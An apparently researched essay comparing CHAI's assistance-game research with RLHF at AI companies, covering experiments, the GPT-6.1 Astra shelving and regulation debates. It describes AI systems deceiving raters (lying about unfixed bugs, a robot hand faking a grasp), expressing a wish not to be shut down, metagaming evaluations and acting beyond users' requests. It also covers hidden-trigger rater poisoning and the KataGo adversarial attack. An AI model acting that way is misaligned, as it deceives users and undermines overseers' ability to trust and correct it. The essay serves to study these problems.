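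In their version, the game repeats over many rounds. In each round the human sees the current preference and acts, the assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive the same reward. Even with only ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10^20 joint strategies. Over enough rounds, their algorithms earn on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

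The guarantee has conditions that would be hard to meet in practice. The human has to follow an algorithm too, and the assistant has to observe the reward after every round. The running time also grows with the number of possible preferences, which is manageable for a thousand preferences but impractical for 10^400. AssistanceZero can handle that many goals but has no such guarantee.

The Minecraft experiment provides less evidence about human models. Recordings of five people were enough to train an assistant that helped other people build houses, which is encouraging for narrow tasks. But the participants had a blueprint to follow, so the experiment did not test whether a machine can learn what people want when they are confused, change their minds or act against their own interests.

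The fourth objection still holds. Shah describes deep learning as a search over possible programs for one that performs well in training. If an assistance game's safety depends on the machine being uncertain about what people want, the program that the search finds must have that uncertainty. Designers can check only how the program behaves on the inputs they try, and of the many programs that behave well on those inputs, only some reason like an assistant.

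After training AssistanceZero, Laidlaw and colleagues switched off its tree search and let the policy head choose actions by itself. The assistant built 27 percent of the house in both cases, so the finished version can skip the planning, which takes a lot of computation. However, the part of the system that explicitly weighed possible houses no longer chose the actions. The policy head may have learned to weigh them too, or it may have learned habits that work on houses like those in training. The test houses were new but came from the same collection as the training houses, so the scores cannot distinguish between these explanations.

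The difference matters for the off switch, since the center's proof is about a machine that defers because it is uncertain. A network that learned to defer in training might behave identically until it meets a situation where what it learned no longer applies. Any method that evaluates a network by its outputs has this weakness, including RLHF, so it is no reason to prefer RLHF. But training a network on an assistance game does not by itself make the center's proofs apply to it. Shah said he would be excited about assistance games if advanced AI seemed likely to come from explicit planning or search.

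### Assistance games in language models

Laidlaw and colleagues left language models to future work but sketched how to train one. The user's and the assistant's messages would be the actions in the game, and a written task description would be the hidden goal. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Scoring the whole conversation would encourage the assistant to ask clarifying questions. The assistant would also gain less from fooling the user, because the judge would have the real task description. A coding assistant could be scored on tests that the user never sees, which would encourage it to fix bugs that the user had not noticed.

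Several groups have since tried parts of this recipe, mostly without setting out to test the center's theory. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) came closest. The simulated user had a goal taken from a real conversation, which was hidden from the assistant but visible to the judges who scored the simulated conversation. The researchers trained otherwise identical assistants with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results.

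Training an assistant with a language model told to play the user made almost no difference to real people, who preferred the trained assistant to the original 51 percent of the time. When the simulated user was a model trained on real users' messages, they preferred the new assistant 58 percent of the time. Role-playing models tend to be too cooperative and to write unusually well-organized messages, so an assistant trained with them is poorly prepared for people who are vague or impatient. Using a larger model to simulate the user helped only when that model was trained on real messages.

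These results support the center's emphasis on the human model and suggest that a more capable language model will not automatically supply a good model of the human. They also show that ordinary reinforcement learning can work on a game of this kind, although PPO failed in Minecraft. It probably worked here because a language model already gives useful answers before this training begins, whereas the Minecraft assistant started from scratch. The gains were large in creative writing, but there was no significant difference in mathematics or coding.

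*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google Research and Georgia Tech, has a simulated user rate each of the assistant's replies from 1 to 5. Using these ratings as the reward worked about as well as using a separate judge and cut the computation by more than half. But this method gives up one of the main attractions of an assistance game, because the simulated user considers only what a real user could notice. An assistant that successfully hides a mistake can still earn a high rating.

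Other methods also assume that the assistant can't see the user's goal, but they don't train it by playing an assistance game. *Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites the center's original paper as a formal account of assistance. It generates conversations in which an "Oracle" assistant can see the simulated user's beliefs and goals, then trains ordinary models to imitate the Oracle's replies without that information. After this training, three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters improved by 27 to 41 percentage points at following users' preferences. But the Oracle has little need to ask what the user wants, so copying it may be a poor way to learn when to ask. Wang and colleagues also describe CollabLLM, an earlier method that is closer to an assistance game because it rewards the assistant over several turns for drawing out the user's intent and advancing the user's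 goal.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) avoids having to infer goals. It trains a coding assistant to increase the programmer's influence over what happens next, for example by writing the predictable parts of a program and leaving the real choices to the programmer. So far the method has been tested only on competitive programming problems.

None of this work shows that any company has used an assistance game to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available. Suh and colleagues trained assistants with at most 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Google's involvement shows that a company with frontier models is studying simulated users, but that paper's simulators were small open models, and the results are not evidence of how Google trains its main products.

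### The center's own test

In 2020, Russell expected most AI researchers to keep the standard model until they saw "convincing evidence that the new model can replace it in practice." He wanted to rebuild many branches of AI to allow for uncertain objectives, and to persuade industry by producing better systems, possibly including recommender systems, personal robots, financial advisors and digital assistants. In the *CHAI 2022 Progress Report*, Russell (2022) repeated that the center was "in only the first phase" of making the new model practical.

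By that standard, assistance games have not yet succeeded. The best demonstration is a house-building game, and it came nine years after the center published the theory. Digital assistants, one of Russell's targets, now have more than a billion users, but companies built them with other methods. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed the experiment that would come closest to meeting the test, but did not run it. It would train a large language model on an assistance game and compare it with the same model trained by RLHF. Suh and colleagues have shown that a small version of such training can produce an assistant that people prefer, so the experiment now looks feasible. Even a clear win would not show whether the model had learned to be uncertain about what people want or only to act as if it were.

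## How the center's work compares with alignment research at AI companies

AI companies did part of what Russell asked for when they began to learn their chatbots' objectives from people instead of writing them by hand. But they used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which lacks the two-player form of an assistance game. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) called RLHF a key component in training OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat. Companies therefore did scale reward learning in the broad sense.

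### How RLHF works

Training starts with a language model that has learned to predict the next word in a large body of text. This pretrained model can continue almost any document, but it has no particular tendency to help. If someone types a question, the model may continue with more questions. Companies therefore usually have people write good answers to sample requests and train the model to imitate those answers.

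Next, the model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a paid rater picks the better one. The company uses many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives a score r(x, y) to an answer y to a request x. Training usually minimizes this loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

L = −log σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) )

Here y₊ is the answer the rater preferred, y₋ is the other one, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If the reward model scores two answers 2 and 1, it predicts a 0.73 probability that the rater will choose the first. The loss is 0.31 if she chooses the first and 1.31 if she chooses the second, so a wrong prediction changes the scores more than a right one.

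In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual quantity to maximize is

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before this stage, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting away from the earlier model. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times as likely loses 0.3 from its score. Without a penalty, the model can drift towards odd answers that score well only because no rater has judged anything like them. Companies can then collect comparisons of the new model's answers and go through the steps again.

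### Where it differs from an assistance game

A standard reward model gives each answer one score, with no indication of how reliable it is. The language model then optimizes the score as if it were correct. This is still Russell's standard model, except that the objective comes from data rather than from an engineer. The drift penalty adds some caution, but it does not depend on how much the system knows about the person it is serving. Developers can use uncertainty in RLHF, for instance by asking raters about the answers whose scores are least certain. Casper and colleagues list this among the ways to get better data. It helps a company decide which ratings to pay for, but it does not give the finished chatbot a reason to defer. The chatbot may still ask clarifying questions if raters preferred answers that included them.

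The human also has a smaller part in RLHF than in an assistance game, where she can plan, teach and respond to what the machine does. RLHF treats her as a noisy source of ratings, and she is usually not the person the system will serve. OpenAI reported that about half of the raters for one of its early systems were Filipino or Bangladeshi and about half were aged 25 to 34. It also selected raters partly for their agreement with its own researchers. A chatbot trained on their choices learns what those raters approved of, which may differ from what its users want.

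The most serious difference concerns deception. Suppose a coding assistant trained on human ratings has failed to fix a bug. It gets a rating of 4 if it reports the failure honestly, 8 if it claims success and the rater believes it, and 0 if the rater detects the lie. Lying gets a higher average rating than honesty whenever the rater detects less than half of the lies. In an assistance game, the reward depends on whether the bug is gone, so a successful lie doesn't increase it.

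Raters have already rewarded this kind of behavior without meaning to. In one case described by Casper and colleagues, people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by judging flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object, which looked the same as grasping it. In another experiment, people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with no time limit.

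An assistance game avoids the incentive to deceive only if training uses the true reward, as it did in the Minecraft experiment. If a developer cannot supply that reward and uses ratings instead, the incentive returns.

### Did the center influence company methods?

Rohin Shah, who studied at the center, thinks its researchers did a lot of the early work behind RLHF. He also sees the change from hand-written reward functions to learned ones as a point in Russell's favor, and he counts it as a successful prediction that today's chatbots behave much more like assistants than autonomous agents. But he doubts that the center's papers on assistance games did much to cause this, and in hindsight he considers them less useful. His doubt deserves more weight than his praise because he worked on assistance games himself.

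The history of RLHF supports the doubt. Casper and colleagues trace the method to revealed preference theory, the idea in economics that people's choices show what they want, and cite uses of it in machine learning from 2007 and 2008. They credit a 2017 paper led by Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, with popularizing the current form. His co-authors included DeepMind researchers and Dario Amodei, who had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* the year before. The basic idea was therefore older than the center, and company researchers made it work with large neural networks.

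The center's researchers were working on similar methods at the time. In 2017, Dorsa Sadigh, Anca Dragan and two colleagues taught a simulated car how people prefer to drive by showing people pairs of trajectories and asking which they preferred. Their system kept a probability distribution over possible reward functions and chose each question to rule out as many as possible. This is closer to Russell's principles than the RLHF used for chatbots, which also uses comparisons but mostly omits the distribution. The work supports Shah's claim that the center contributed early, but it does not show that companies needed the contribution.

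The companies' written rules for their models show a similar pattern. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models to work out what the user wants and to consider asking when a request is unclear. It also bars them from adopting self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as goals of their own. An assistance game would lead to much the same behavior, but any company that sells an assistant has commercial reasons to want it to work out what users want and ask about unclear requests.

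The center relied on a machine's uncertainty to make it defer to human correction. Anthropic instead asks Claude, in the constitution it published in January 2026, to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight. It wants this priority to hold even if Claude is confident in its own judgment, in case training has given the model bad values. This rule is closer to what Carey recommended and to Benavoli and colleagues' ranking of shutdown above every task. However, a written priority is only a target for training and doesn't guarantee how the trained model will behave.

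The center's influence on companies is easier to see in the people who moved there. Shah went to DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, where he has worked on AI safety. Dragan later joined the company to lead work on safety and alignment. In 2023 Russell listed Michael Dennis, a new graduate of the center, as going to DeepMind and Adam Gleave as going to FAR.AI. These moves put people who had thought about alignment for years close to frontier models, but did not visibly bring assistance games into company training.

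### What a university can do that a company cannot

Companies have far more computing power, and they can study models that nobody else has. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of its frontier models, describes experiments that a university could hardly run. In one, OpenAI forecasts misbehavior by simulating deployment with traffic from its internal use of Codex, its coding tool. In another, it looks during training for "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how the developers are testing or grading it. By contrast, the language-model experiments closest to assistance games have used only small models.

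Academics can still find faults that developers have missed if they have access to the system. The center's best example is its attack on KataGo, a free, open-source program that plays Go far better than any human. Tony Wang, Gleave, Dennis, Russell and others trained a second program solely to beat it. The attacker played poorly by ordinary standards and lost to human amateurs, but it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attacker got KataGo to surround a small group of stones, then surrounded KataGo's stones in turn. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late to save them. Russell called this a "silly strategy that no human would fall for." A strong amateur player on the team learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help.

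KataGo's developers responded by training it on examples of the attack. In 2024 Gleave and colleagues tested that defense and two others, one of which used a different type of neural network. The defenses stopped some of the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them. The result matters for alignment because KataGo had advantages that a chatbot lacks. Go has exact rules and a known objective, and KataGo had played an enormous number of games against itself. It played extremely well on average, but still had a flaw that an opponent could exploit nearly every time. The experiment provides little evidence about preferences, since the objective in Go is known, and it does not use the theory of assistance games.

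Another advantage of academic work is that it can give the public a systematic account of a method's faults, as the 2023 survey of RLHF did. Casper and colleagues observed that research and product teams already knew about many of these faults, but that few people had set them out systematically in public. At least six of the survey's 32 authors had ties to the center, including Dragan, Sadigh, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two of the center's doctoral students. None of the 32 listed a frontier AI company as an affiliation.

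The survey separates tractable problems, which better RLHF could solve, from fundamental ones, which would require another method or additional safeguards. The tractable problems include careless raters, unrepresentative groups of raters, and malicious raters who might plant a hidden trigger by preferring harmful answers whenever a certain phrase appears. The fundamental problems include people's inability to judge very difficult work and the model's incentive to mislead them. The survey also cites evidence that models trained with RLHF expressed a wish not to be shut down, the behavior that the center's off-switch paper was meant to prevent.

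Some of this has changed since 2023. The survey called for companies to disclose more about their training so that outsiders could audit it, and companies now publish much more about how their models misbehave. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra covers deceiving users about code and how the model behaves when its search tool is broken. It also includes alignment evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator. Companies have also moved part of their training to tasks that a program can check, such as math problems and software tests. These checks don't depend on whether an answer persuades a person, though a model can still exploit gaps in what they cover. The fundamental problems remain wherever a person has to judge the answer.

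University researchers are also freer to criticize the industry as a whole. In February 2026, Russell warned that the largest technology companies were recklessly gambling with humanity's future (Fortune, 2026). An employee of one of those companies would risk more by saying so. But working outside the companies also means that the center's researchers must judge frontier models largely by what the companies choose to release.

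### The dispute after GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar." Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Jain said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond users' requests without checking back with them. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called the decision a delay and reported that the model had also become more persistent in completing tasks.

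Assistance games are supposed to prevent an AI system from going ahead without checking back. But the episode is not a test of the center's theory, because Jain described how the model behaved without identifying which part of its training was responsible, and nobody has trained a comparable model on an assistance game.

The case also supports the companies to some extent. Their methods produce the systems people use, and OpenAI found the problem in its own tests before any public release. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave the company credit for that. But he also reported that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones, so honesty had not improved along with capability. He also objected that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

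Russell responded, "I think it's about time," according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. In the same interview, which the Ukrainian news site InternetUA summarized in *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he called perfect alignment unattainable. He said he had first used the term in 2014 and now regretted it, because it leads people to think the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want. He also rejected the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run by itself.

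Russell's new remarks mostly restate the case for keeping machines uncertain, though they sound like a retreat from the center's program. He criticizes the word "alignment" more than he criticizes assistance games. The remarks are in some tension with the phrase "provably beneficial", because the proofs depend on a correct model of humans, and researchers who cannot specify preferences will have trouble specifying that model too.

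Russell demands that governments certify models before companies can sell them. He contrasted this with a proposal from Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, whose open letter *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued for slowing AI development without stopping it. InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026) describes both positions. Amodei compared his plan to the safety car in Formula 1, which slows every driver in dangerous conditions while the race continues. He wanted independent safety evaluators inside the companies, common standards (possibly backed by regulation) for leading developers in democratic countries, and an attempt to bring authoritarian states into a wider agreement. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported the letter.

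Russell answered that safety requirements should not depend on how much time a slower race allows. A new airliner may carry passengers only after it has passed its tests and a government has certified it, and if that takes more than a year, the manufacturer has to wait. He acknowledged some overlap between Amodei's letter and his own position. Amodei wrote the letter before Russell's criticism, but it contains the companies' main answer to it, which is that developers can keep improving their models if independent evaluators and shared rules keep pace with the risks.

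Russell has the stronger argument about who should decide. Under voluntary pacing, the company that stands to profit from a release still judges whether the model is safe enough, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. His comparison with aircraft is weaker on what a certificate would show. Engineers know a great deal about why an airliner stays up, while KataGo would have passed any test based on ordinary games of Go. Russell wrote in 2023 that developers must be able to prove a system will work even in unexpected situations. Neither the companies nor the center can prove that about a large language model today. If regulators required such a proof, they would in effect ban frontier models. If they accepted less, they would have to rely on the kind of tests that companies and outside evaluators already run, although a government rather than the developer would decide whether the results were good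 enough.
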